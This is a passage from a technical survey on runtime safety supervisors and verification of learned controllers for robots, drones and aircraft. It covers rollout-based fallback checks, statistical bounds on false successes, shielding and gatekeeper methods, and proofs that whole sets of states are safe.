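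*ConDR* also tries to make its errors cautious by training toward a function that never exceeds the true value. On one benchmark, *Contract2Reach* (2026) reports less than a tenth as many false successes as a rival method, MPC-DeepReach, while the original DeepReach labelled nearly every state safe. On a problem with 40 state variables, however, *Contract2Reach* reports a higher false-success rate than MPC-DeepReach.

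These last three papers concern only staying safe, so their rates don't directly apply to reaching a target. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied reach-avoid sets in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*. They tested the drone race on slices of its twelve-dimensional state space, varying two to four state variables and fixing the rest. To find the correct labels, they simulated the policy from every point of a grid on each slice. Every method they compared did worse on the slice whose states appeared less often in training.

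### Why judging by rollouts gives zero

Hsu and colleagues also tried labelling each state by a rollout of the learned policy instead of by the network's value. For the single cars, this brought the false-success rate to "exactly 0, by construction". A simulated run that reaches the target without failing shows that a successful control sequence exists, so its starting state belongs to the reach-avoid set of the simulated system.

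The false-failure rates remained above zero, at 4.8 percent for the first car and 2.5 percent for the second. False failures are states from which a better policy would have succeeded. The rates must come from a comparison with the exact set, which Hsu and colleagues knew from geometry, because comparing rollouts with themselves would give no errors of either kind.

The false-success rate of zero holds only in simulation, and it requires exactly repeatable runs, with the same policy, the same dynamics and no disturbance that could vary between runs. If disturbances are random, a state with a success probability of 0.9 passes a single rollout nine times in ten, so the rate is no longer zero even in simulation. In the pursuit game, the exhaustive test showed that 33 percent of the rollout labels were wrong.

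On a real machine, the false-success rate of zero holds only as far as the simulator predicts the machine's motion. Hsu and colleagues expect the rate to stay far below the network's own rate if the simulator is slightly wrong, but they did not measure this. They propose running such rollouts during operation, as part of a supervisor. Rollouts made in advance can instead bound the error rate across a whole set of labels.

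### A bound from independent starts

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a set S that a network labels successful. They draw N states from S independently, run the policy from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then choose a violation rate ε and a small number β that satisfy

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

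where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence at least 1−β, the share of S from which the policy fails is then at most ε.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if each run fails with probability ε. If the failure probability were higher, so few failures would be even less likely. So if more than a share ε of S were bad, a result this good would occur with probability at most β. The engineer has to tolerate an error rate of up to ε. This rate is the share of predicted successes that fail, which is what a supervisor's designer needs to know.

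If no run fails, only the term (1−ε)ᴺ remains, and the condition becomes

N ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 368,396 runs without a failure. One failure among them would raise the bound from 1.0 to about 1.1 in ten thousand. Confidence is cheap, since going from β = 0.001 to β = 10⁻¹⁶ multiplies the number of runs by only 5.3. A low error rate is expensive, because dividing ε by ten takes ten times as many runs:

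| ε | β | Runs needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 66 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 368,396 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,684,118 |

Lin and Bansal's main example has three simulated cars that must not collide. The system has nine state variables, and its value function comes from DeepReach. Their earlier method accepted only sets in which no sampled run failed, so they raised the threshold that the learned value has to exceed, which shrinks the set. At 99.999 percent assurance (ε = 10⁻⁵), the set occupied 56 percent of the state space. Accepting some failures let them lower the threshold, and at 99.974 percent assurance the verified set occupied 81 percent.

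The looser bound allows a violation rate 26 times as high as the tighter one. Since no failures were observed in the smaller set, those observed in the larger set came from the region that the lower threshold added, which makes up 25 percent of the state space. If all the permitted failures lie in that region, the failure rate there can reach 0.084 percent, about three times the average rate that the bound allows.

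In another test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, or 0.0198 percent. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.021 percent at 90 percent confidence and about 0.027 percent at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ (β = 10⁻¹⁶). With millions of runs, sampling error is a minor concern.

Their reach-avoid example did much worse at first. A rocket with six state variables had to reach a landing zone while avoiding no-go zones, and no threshold gave a usable set at ε = 10⁻⁴. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting optimistic errors a thousand times more heavily than cautious ones. The verified set grew from nothing to 0.19 of the state space. This improvement came entirely from the better network, since the bound only measures how good a given set is.

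*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* reports the volume of the set a network learns and the volume of the part that passes such a test, at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. In one experiment, the test certified the entire state space under study. A set certified at this level may still contain one failing state in a hundred.

### Scenario optimization and conformal prediction

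Lin and Bansal derive the inequality twice, once from scenario optimization and once from conformal prediction, two fields that had developed it separately. Scenario optimization takes a requirement that should hold for almost all cases and enforces it on N sampled cases instead. The user may discard the k worst samples in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Conformal prediction scores each held-out sample by how badly it turned out and uses a high quantile of the scores as the limit for future cases.

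Here, both methods rank the runs by their worst margins and set a limit that all but k of them satisfy. Lin and Bansal prove that the conformal problem reduces to a scenario problem, and both lead to the inequality above. The conformal version also gives a Beta distribution for the safe share of S, with parameters N−k and k+1. Its mean, (N−k)/(N+1), is almost equal to the share of runs that succeeded.

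Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that the error rate in the conformal version has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. An engineer who counts the failures first and then derives the error rate from that count has in effect chosen among N+1 possible guarantees, and has to replace β with β/(N+1) to compensate.

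Lin and Bansal's conformal proof uses the observed count, so it needs this correction. Their inequality holds without the correction, because it also follows from the argument above about unlikely draws, which Dietrich and colleagues call the holdout method. That argument allows k to be whatever value the test produces.

This kind of verification requires that the set be fixed before the test. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses it to choose a threshold δ, keeping only states whose learned value exceeds δ, so that at most a share ε of them is unsafe. If an engineer tries many thresholds on test data and keeps the one with the best result, part of that result is luck. As one of their baselines, Deglurkar and colleagues applied Lin and Bansal's method to the drone race with eight sample sizes and ten thresholds, and picked the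 smallest of the 80 bounds, which was between 0.003 and 0.015 depending on the slice. Each bound was allowed to be wrong one time in ten, so the smallest of the 80 no longer has 90 percent confidence.

The same problem arises during operation in *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026). When the drone leaves the region certified in advance, the program draws 158 states from a ball around the nearest certified point and simulates the policy from each. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball and draws again. The paper leaves certification of the whole procedure to future work. A ball with too many failing states passes a given round with probability at most β, so a crude correction for M rounds is to bound the chance that any such ball passes by Mβ.

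Smith and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because a lower value would have required more runs than the drone could simulate in time. Under the exact inequality, however, 66 runs would have been enough for ε = 0.1, and 158 failure-free runs support an ε of about 0.043.

Their certificate for the precomputed region uses a different denominator: all sampled states, including those outside the region. It bounds the probability that a sampled state is certified but fails. If the region held a fifth of the sampled states, half of its states could fail without violating a bound of 0.1.

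### What an average over starts leaves out

The number of runs in the inequality does not depend on the number of state variables. A test at ε = 10⁻⁴ needs 368,396 failure-free runs whether the system has two variables or forty. Deglurkar and colleagues note that this is odd, since networks get harder to train as dimensions are added. The number stays the same because the bound limits only the total share of failing states under one chosen distribution of starts, usually a uniform one, and not where those states are.

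Locating the errors takes far more samples. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* studies the related problem of using sampled end points to reconstruct the set of states a system can end up in, and proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With twelve variables, its lower bound implies that any method needs at least about 280 million samples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that it can recover every such set to within a tenth of its starting radius. That figure assumes that the dynamics do not spread nearby states apart. If they do, the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the time horizon.

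*Contract2Reach* gives an example of errors that barely show up in an average. Its 40-variable problem has one "publisher" that influences 39 "subscribers". On slices where some subscribers vary together with the publisher and the rest stay fixed, MPC-DeepReach sometimes drew no boundary. These slices take up a negligible share of the 40-dimensional space, so the overall false-success rate barely changed. However, a real system whose subscribers moved together would operate on exactly those slices.

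The supervisor intervenes only when the system approaches the edge of the set, and a nominal controller built for speed will often take it there. Learned values are close to zero near the edge, so a small error is enough to change the sign. The states that the system visits most can therefore be the ones with the least reliable labels.

Suppose a set passes the test at ε = 10⁻⁴, and all its failing states lie in a strip along the edge that makes up 1 percent of the set's volume. Up to 1 percent of the states in the strip can then fail. If the machine spends half its time in the strip, up to 0.5 percent of the states it visits are false successes, which is fifty times the certified rate.

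In general, if the machine visits no part of the set more than c times as often as the test did, the failing share of visited states is at most cε. In the example, c is 50. Usually c is unknown in advance, and it has no upper limit if the machine keeps to a thin slice of the space. Smith and colleagues state that their ε applies to the distribution used for verification, "not the closed-loop runtime distribution". If Fontanari and colleagues' explanation is right, their supervisor's 97.2 percent success rate with a threshold of 99 percent is an example of this effect in practice.

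The bound also applies only to the conditions simulated in the runs. Lin and Bansal consider systems without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. If each run includes a randomly drawn disturbance, the inequality bounds the failure rate over random starts and disturbances together. With a learned adversary instead, it bounds the failure rate against only that adversary. No number of such runs would have revealed the defensive moves that the exhaustive search found.

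### From starting states to hours of operation

Safety engineers often want a failure rate per hour, but multiplying ε by the number of checks per hour may not give a valid one. A supervisor that checks the state 30 times a second makes 108,000 checks an hour, so with ε = 10⁻⁴ the product is about eleven failures an hour.

That figure is meaningless, partly because the checks are not independent. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so an error at one usually persists at the next. After a false success, the fallback policy would fail if it took over, but no harm is done if the nominal controller gets the machine through without it. ε also describes uniformly sampled starting states, so it doesn't give the share of the 108,000 checks that are wrong. Two robots can have the same ε even if one never enters the faulty part of its set, and so has an hourly rate of zero, while the other has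 to use its fallback policy there on every lap and may fail each time.

A usable estimate of the failure rate multiplies the number of takeovers per hour by the fraction that fail. If the fallback policy takes over 20 times an hour and fails in one takeover out of a thousand, the machine fails about once in 50 hours. The engineer has to measure that fraction on states where takeovers happen, drawn from separate missions so that the samples are independent.

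Alternatively, the engineer can count each hour-long simulated mission as one test and apply the same inequality. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 29,956 missions without a failure, or about 3.4 years of simulated time. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, it takes 42 years. Computers can run the missions in parallel, so neither figure is prohibitive.

But an hourly rate depends on which states the nominal controller takes the machine to, so the engineer has to measure it again after every retraining. The bound for uniform starts stays valid because it depends only on the set and the fallback policy.

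## How the runtime supervisor works

Hsu and colleagues propose that a supervisor can judge an action by simulating its consequences rather than relying on a learned value function. They treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle," meaning that the supervisor relies on the policy to reach the target only if a simulated run gets there.

### One decision cycle

At every control step, the nominal controller proposes an action u. The supervisor simulates that action for one step and then simulates the fallback policy from the resulting state. If this run reaches the target within H simulated steps without entering the failure set, the machine executes u. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

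```
function RECOVERABLE(y):
    for k = 0 to H:
        if y is in the failure set: return false
        if y is in the target set:  return true
        y ← simulate(y, fallback(y))
    return false

at every control step:
    x ← current state
    u ← nominal(x)
    if RECOVERABLE(simulate(x, u)): apply u
    else:                           apply fallback(x)
```

In the one-variable example, the target is between −0.2 and 0.2. The fallback pushes toward zero as hard as it can, and the simulation uses the strongest outward disturbance. If the nominal controller proposes u = 1 at x = 0.49, the simulated next state is 0.5099. This is past the edge at 0.5, so the fallback cannot bring the state back, and the supervisor applies u = −1 instead. If the nominal controller proposes u = 0, the next state is 0.4999, and the fallback can still reach the target, but it needs 805 steps. A supervisor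 with H = 1,000 would accept this action, and one with H = 500 would reject it. A short horizon therefore makes the supervisor stricter than necessary, but not less safe.

### Why a safe option always remains

The guarantee rests on recursive feasibility: if the fallback can reach the target safely now, it still can after the next action, whichever controller chose that action. The proof needs six premises:

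1. From the first state, the fallback reaches the target safely within H steps.
2. The simulator predicts the next state exactly. If there are disturbances, the check covers every disturbance within the assumed bound.
3. The supervisor knows the current state exactly and finishes its check before the action is due.
4. From a given state, the fallback takes the same action in operation as in simulation.
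5. The failure set does not change, or the state includes whatever changes it, such as the position of a moving obstacle.
6. The target contains no failure states, and the fallback keeps the system in the target once it is there.

Induction on t shows that at every step the state x_t is outside the failure set and the fallback can bring it safely to the target within H steps. Premise 1 makes this true at t = 0. Suppose it is true at step t. If the supervisor accepts u, it has simulated a successful fallback run from the predicted next state, which matches the real next state by premise 2. If the supervisor rejects u, the fallback acts. When x_t is outside the target, the fallback takes the first step of a successful run, and the rest of that run is a successful run from the next state. When x_t is already in the target, premise 6 keeps the next state there. The claim therefore holds at t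 + 1, so the system never enters the failure set.

The proof holds for any nominal controller and doesn't require a good fallback policy. A poor fallback succeeds from fewer states, so the supervisor rejects more actions, but it still accepts only those from which the fallback can recover.

The proof does not cover what happens between control steps. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a finite number of points along a path does not strictly show that the whole path stays in the allowed region. They suggest using smaller time steps or shrinking the allowed region by a computed margin.

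### Why simulating the nominal controller is not enough

A simpler supervisor, which simulates the nominal controller for a limited time and intervenes only if that run enters the failure set, is unsafe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes this strategy as popular and gives a counterexample. The fallback controller can hold the system in a safe starting state forever, but the nominal controller moves it to a second state, which is not a failure but from which both controllers lead to failure. A supervisor that simulates one step ahead detects no failure and allows the move. A ten-step simulation has the same problem if the system takes more than ten steps to fail.

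The supervisor avoids this problem by checking whether the next state is in a recoverable set, which contains no failure states and which the fallback never leaves. Miller and colleagues prove by the same kind of induction that this is safe. The rollout in the pseudocode checks one state at a time for whether it belongs to such a set, so nobody has to compute the whole set in advance.

The experiments are harder to interpret than the proof. In a simulated cruise-control task, a supervisor based on simulated lookahead let the following car get too close in two of three variations, and a supervisor based on reachable sets did so in one variation. The paper presents these failures as instances of the counterexample, but it also says that the check in this task used the recoverable set, which the proof covers. The failures may have happened because the altered starting conditions in those variations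 lay outside the set, which would break the first premise.

### The target has to be a place to stay

The sixth premise is easy to overlook because a reach-avoid set does not require it. When the target in the one-variable example lies between −2 and −1, the fallback reaches the target from every state between −2 and 0.5.

Once the state is below −1, however, the drift is stronger than full control. Even with no disturbance, a state at −1.01 crosses −2 after 463 steps of full control against the drift. Under the worst disturbance, a state at −1 crosses after 111 steps. The supervisor does not detect this because a state inside the target passes the check immediately, without any simulated fallback steps. It therefore accepts the nominal controller's actions until the state is almost at −2. At −1.99, full control under the worst disturbance still leaves the next state at −2.005, so both the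 check and the fallback fail.

For safety to last, the target therefore has to be controlled invariant, and the fallback has to include a controller that keeps the system there. Engineers usually choose such sets from knowledge of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a parked ground vehicle, an aircraft flying a holding circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. They warn that a set of exact rest states has no volume, so the slightest push moves the system out of it. A surrounding region from which the controller brings the system back is a better target.

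A larger terminal region also shortens the runs that the supervisor simulates at each step, and shorter predictions are less sensitive to noise. Finding a larger region takes more work in advance.

### Able to arrive but never arriving

Hsu and colleagues write that the fallback steers the system away from the edge of the set and thus maintains "safety and liveness". The proof above supports only part of this claim, because the system can still reach the target at every step but nothing forces it to go there.

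In the one-variable example with the target in the middle and no disturbance, a nominal controller that always proposes u = −0.4 holds the state at exactly 0.4. The fallback could reach the target from there in 29 steps, so every check succeeds and the supervisor never intervenes, even though the system never reaches the target.

Requiring the system to reach the target by step N closes this gap. At step t, the supervisor accepts an action only if the fallback can reach the target from the resulting state within the remaining N − t − 1 steps. If the fallback can meet the deadline at the start, the same induction shows that it can still meet it at every later step, so the system must have arrived by the time no steps remain. With N = 100, the supervisor lets the nominal controller hold the state at 0.4 for 71 steps, then the fallback takes over and reaches the target at step 100.

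If a task has no natural deadline, the supervisor can use a progress condition instead. It can reject any action that increases the number of steps the fallback needs to reach the target, and switch to the fallback whenever that number has not fallen for m − 1 steps. A system that starts 29 steps from the target then arrives within 29m steps.

Without such a condition, there may be no best way to use the nominal controller. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the system earns a reward each time it visits one state but must at some point visit another, the goal. Going to the goal means missing one reward, and discounting makes that loss smaller the later it comes. Waiting another round therefore always raises the total, but waiting forever breaks the requirement, so no policy is optimal.

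### Other rules for stepping in

**A threshold on the learned value.** *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule for a learned safety value: apply the nominal action while V(x) > 0, and otherwise apply the action with the highest learned value. This check is among those that need the least computation, because the supervisor only has to evaluate a network. However, it intervenes at the last moment and accepts every state that the network wrongly rates as safe.

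When time advances in steps, the rule can fail even if the value function is exact. In the one-variable example, V(0.49) is 0.195, so the rule would allow u = 1, and the worst disturbance would carry the state past the edge before the next check. The supervisor should instead evaluate the predicted next state, or the value Q(x, u) of the proposed action.

**Model predictive shielding** is the decision cycle described above, which needs one simulated run per check. Osbert Bastani's original version uses one component to recover the system and another to keep it in the safe region.

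Shielding can reject a nominal controller that is safe. Miller and colleagues change their earlier example so that the nominal controller returns from the second state to the first, while the fallback still fails from the second. The nominal controller can now run forever safely, but shielding blocks its first move every time because the fallback could not recover the system after that move.

**Gatekeeper**, by Devansh Agrawal and colleagues, uses the same simulated runs but varies when the fallback takes over. Valid(x, T) holds if the system, starting from x, stays safe and ends in the terminal set when it follows the nominal controller for a time T and then the fallback. Gatekeeper searches for the largest valid T up to a horizon T_H. If that T is positive, the nominal controller continues. If it is zero or no T is valid, the fallback acts.

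Kim and colleagues prove that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Shielding accepts a state x exactly when Valid(x, Δt) holds, where Δt is the time between checks. If Δt is no longer than T_H, gatekeeper's search includes T = Δt, so for any state that shielding accepts, gatekeeper finds a valid time of at least Δt and accepts it too. If the search tests only T = Δt, the two methods are identical. In the changed example from Miller and colleagues, gatekeeper would test two nominal steps, find that they lead back to the first state, and let the nominal controller run.

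The search requires more simulation, and it assumes that the nominal controller will behave exactly as simulated. Safety depends on this assumption because, partway through an accepted nominal stretch, the system can be in a state from which the fallback would fail if it took over immediately. The supervisor must therefore be able to run the nominal controller's program in advance, which it cannot do if that controller is a human pilot.

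**Backup control barrier functions.** A control barrier function h is positive on a safe set, and the supervisor limits how fast it may fall. In the simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some α > 0. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may shrink, so a positive h never reaches zero. The backup version takes h(x) to be the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback run, or the margin by which the run ends inside the terminal set if that is smaller.

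At each step, the supervisor simulates the fallback policy and computes how the current control would change the margins at several points along the simulated run. It then solves a small optimization problem to find the control closest to the nominal one that satisfies the condition at all those points. It intervenes whenever the nominal control violates the condition at any point. The fallback policy never has to act, but the calculation needs a differentiable model.

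Kim and colleagues also relate this method to gatekeeper. If the barrier method leaves the nominal control unchanged at a state and at all nearby states in its safe set, gatekeeper accepts that state. They do not claim this for states on the boundary of the region where the barrier method is inactive.

They compared the methods in two simulated driving tasks, with five random starts in each:

| Method | Hallway: nominal control | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: time per step | Highway: nominal control | Highway: time per step |
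|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, runs in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, an obstacle as wide as the corridor passes repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. The fallback drives the robot to the pocket. With shielding or the barrier function, the robot retreated there every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With Gatekeeper, which searched up to ten seconds ahead, the robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then drove to the goal.

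In this case, the supervisor rather than the nominal controller kept the system from reaching the goal. The pocket was part of the terminal set, so returning to it counted as success. A deadline for reaching the terminal set would therefore not have helped, and the deadline would have had to apply to the goal itself.

In the highway task, which all methods completed, shielding and the barrier function made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because their checks depended on whether the emergency lane change would work. The proofs compare the methods only at the same state. Different decisions lead to different states, so gatekeeper could still intervene more often over a whole trip. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when its search uses a short horizon or a coarse grid of switching times.

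Supervisors that switch between two controllers can flip back and forth at the edge of the set. Hobbs and colleagues mention that this can wear actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to latch the fallback so that it keeps control until some release condition holds. Another is to adjust the nominal action gradually, as barrier functions do.

Oh and colleagues do this with a learned value, so they need no model of the dynamics. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, state the condition as

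Q(x, u) ≥ β · Q(x, fallback(x))

with β between 0 and 1. The supervisor searches for the action closest to the nominal one that meets this condition, which takes repeated evaluations of the network. A larger β makes it intervene earlier. If Q were exact, the value would stay positive from one step to the next. With a learned Q there is no such proof.

Oh and colleagues tested their filter on 83 people in a car-racing simulator. The filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unaided driving, without reducing the drivers' comfort or sense of control. It also improved comfort, satisfaction and the sense of control compared with a filter that switches at the last moment, and was at least as robust.

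Miller and colleagues train a network to switch between the two controllers directly. It receives rewards for using the nominal controller and a penalty for failure. For a system with n states, discount factor γ and largest reward r_max, they prove that a penalty of r_max / (γⁿ(1−γ)) is large enough to make any optimal policy safe, if a safe policy exists. In practice they replace n with the number of steps in a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 times the largest reward.

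In an aircraft task, the switch took under 4 milliseconds to decide, compared with 193 for a reachable-set method, and it used the nominal controller 89 percent of the time instead of 65. In a task with an obstacle on the ground, the reachable-set method did better, using the nominal controller 78 percent of the time compared with 53 for the switch. The safety theorem applies only to an optimal policy, and training does not guarantee one. The trained switches had no failures in 100 random trials of each task, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate for each task is below about 3 percent.

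### Supervisors in aircraft

Engineers used this design long before they applied it to learned controllers. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It switches from a complex controller to a simple, well-tested one. The automatic ground-collision system that saved the F-16 student pilot in 2016 uses this design and entered service in the autumn of 2014. The system predicts the path of a recovery maneuver, compares it with a terrain map, and starts the maneuver if the path would hit the ground. The maneuver is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.

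According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a psychological study of the system's development and deployment, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

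### What supervision costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, a supervisor does not reduce the controller's long-run task performance, even though it forbids some actions. The result requires the nominal controller to learn with the supervisor in place and to be deployed with it.

Write φ(x, u) for the action that the supervisor passes on when the nominal controller proposes u. The learning problem is then

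V(x) = max over u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ · expected V(x⁺) }

where r is the reward and x⁺ is the state that follows φ(x, u). A perfect supervisor leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. As u runs through all possible actions, φ(x, u) therefore runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is the same as if the controller had been choosing the best safe action all along, and because it is a contraction, it has only one solution.

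The theorem assumes that the supervisor intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. It also assumes that every training run starts in that set, that the rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and supervisor do not change over time. The learning algorithm must be one that would converge without the supervisor. The theorem covers only the performance that the algorithm approaches in the limit.

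The first of these conditions is the hardest to meet, because nobody can compute the largest safe set for most large systems. A rollout supervisor that satisfies the six premises accepts only actions from which its own fallback can recover. By the same argument, the controller can then become the best among those the supervisor permits, but that controller may be much worse than the best safe one. In the modified example from Miller and colleagues, a controller that earns a reward for every nominal action earns nothing under shielding, although it would be safe to use the nominal controller forever.

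When a controller is trained under a supervisor, an unsafe proposal receives the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so training does not discourage unsafe proposals. Removing the supervisor after training could therefore be dangerous, even if the system never failed with it in place.

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks: driving to a goal among pillars, and circling quickly inside a walled square. Their rollout supervisor simulated up to 100 steps and treated the robot as having reached safety once it had nearly stopped. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A supervisor that applied a threshold to the learned value allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard methods without a supervisor. Its thresholds were chosen by searching for high reward and few violations, so this result may overstate its performance.

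Controllers trained with either supervisor earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. In the circling task, the rollout supervisor also made learning faster, probably because the robot spent less time driving into walls. These results show that an imperfect supervisor need not reduce performance, at least in tasks where the robot can always stop and the simulator is also the test environment.

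A robot holding an object in its fingers cannot make itself safe by stopping. Chuang and colleagues trained a network to move objects into requested positions with a 16-joint hand, then added a second network that corrects the first one's actions to avoid drops. On the real hand, over 1,200 goals with each setup, the corrections cut drops from 16 to 4 but lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. With the tolerances halved to 1 centimeter and 0.2 radians, they lowered the share by more, from 75.6 to 67.2 percent. When the hand relied on a wrist camera instead of motion capture, the corrections cut drops from 88 to 46.

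This correction network has no formal guarantee. It was also trained on top of one particular task controller, so a new controller may need a new filter. Training the original filter took about four hours.

Chuang and colleagues compared their filter in simulation with filters based on a learned safety value, using a rubber duck as the object. Without a filter, the hand reached 92.1 percent of goals and dropped the duck on 9.1 percent. Their filter reached 91.3 percent with 4.5 percent drops. A smooth value-based filter had a similar drop rate, 4.8 percent, but reached only 82.0 percent of goals. The filter that switched at the last moment did worst of the three, with 79.3 percent of goals reached and 8.2 percent drops. Compared with using no filter, it lowered the share of goals reached by almost 13 percentage points and the drop rate by less than one.

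## Proofs that cover every state in a set

A supervisor must be able to identify the states from which its fallback can recover. Statistical tests can bound the share of mislabelled states, but they cannot show which states those are. A proof has to cover every state in a set and every disturbance the model allows. No computer can simulate infinitely many states, so a proof combines a finite computation with a bound on what can happen between the computed points.

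Methods that check a certificate's conditions only on random samples, as *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes, leave a small region without any guarantee.

### A rollout with a growing margin

Li and colleagues developed two methods for proving that a whole ball of states lies in the reach-avoid set. Both start from a rollout of the learned policy, which does not have to be optimal. The faster method needs only Lipschitz constants:

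1. Simulate the policy from the center of the ball, x̄₀, without disturbance. Record the states x̄_t and the controls.
2. Suppose the same controls act on any other state in the ball, under any disturbance of size at most ε_d. After t steps, the distance from x̄_t is at most Δ_t = L_xᵗ ε_x + (1 + L_x + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d.
3. Subtract from each margin the most it could change over that distance, which gives l(x̄_t) − L_l Δ_t and g(x̄_t) − L_g Δ_t.
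4. Look for a step t at which the reduced target margin is positive and the reduced safety margin has been positive at every step up to t. If there is one, the whole ball belongs to the reach-avoid set.

ε_x is the radius of the ball. L_x and L_d are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and the disturbance, and L_l and L_g are those of the two margins. The first term of Δ_t is the initial distance, which can grow by a factor of L_x per step. The second term adds up the disturbances, each of which contributes at most L_d ε_d and can also grow by a factor of L_x at each later step.

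The certificate covers only the recorded controls. After a disturbance moves the state, the network might output different controls, and the bound in step 2 would no longer apply. A supervisor that relies on this proof therefore has to apply the recorded controls or run the check again.

In the one-variable example, L_x is 1.01, L_d is 0.01 and ε_d is 0.5, so for a single starting state Δ_t = 0.5(1.01ᵗ − 1). From step 34 on, Δ_t exceeds 0.2, the half-width of the target, so the method can certify only states that reach the target within 33 steps under the worst disturbance. Those states lie within about 0.284 of zero, while the true reach-avoid set extends to 0.5. The method misses the other states because it fixes the controls in advance, whereas a controller that observed the disturbance could counteract it.

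### A tighter bound from cone programming

The second method keeps the recorded controls but describes the reachable states more precisely. It uses second-order cone programs, optimization problems whose constraints can limit the length of a vector, such as the disturbance. These problems are convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a solver can find the worst case over infinitely many states and disturbances.

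The method first bounds the dynamics from above and below by linear functions, for instance from a Taylor series. It replaces the target with a flat-sided region inside it, and the allowed region with one described by linear and quadratic functions. At each step, the solver finds the lowest value each margin can take over all reachable states. If the lowest values are positive in the same pattern as in step 4, the ball is certified. For the drone race, this takes six minimizations for the target and five for the constraints at every step.

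The gain comes from tracking the direction of each error, whereas a Lipschitz constant applies the fastest possible growth rate to all errors. For a point mass moving along a line with a time step of 0.1 seconds, an initial error in position and velocity grows at most about tenfold in 100 steps, but the Lipschitz bound allows for a factor of 148. The one-variable example, however, has only one direction and linear dynamics, so both methods certify the same states, and tighter bounds do not make up for the missing feedback.

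### The drone race and the highway

Li and colleagues tested both methods on the twelve-variable drone race and on a simulated highway maneuver with ten state variables. In the race, the controlled drone has to overtake another drone and fly through a gate 0.3 meters in radius. The disturbance is the unpredictable part of the other drone's acceleration, up to 0.1 m/s². On the highway, a car overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one.

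Both methods are fast enough to run during operation. For balls of radius 0.1, they checked at least ten states per second, looking 15 steps ahead in the race and 30 on the highway. The Lipschitz method is faster and suits a tight control loop. Cone programming takes longer but is useful when the Lipschitz bound fails to certify a state. Because both methods certify every state in a ball, they also tolerate an error in the measured state, as long as the true state is inside the ball.

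They then measured how often the learned policy succeeded under random disturbances:

| Starting states drawn from | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| A large region of the state space | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| The learned reach-avoid set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| The set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

Of the states that the network predicted would succeed, 11.1 percent failed in the race and 0.8 percent failed on the highway. No state in the certified set failed. These results agree with the theory but test it only weakly, because random disturbances are rarely the worst ones. The size of the certified sets also matters, but there is less evidence about it. Li and colleagues plot the certified volumes as curves and do not state what fraction of the learned set each method kept.

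The computation needed to check one ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially. A twelve-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1, which would take about 2,400 years to check at ten per second. Offline certification is therefore realistic mainly for lower-dimensional slices of the state space, such as positions near the gate at fixed velocities. Certifying the current state online is the more natural use.

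### Certificates for random disturbances

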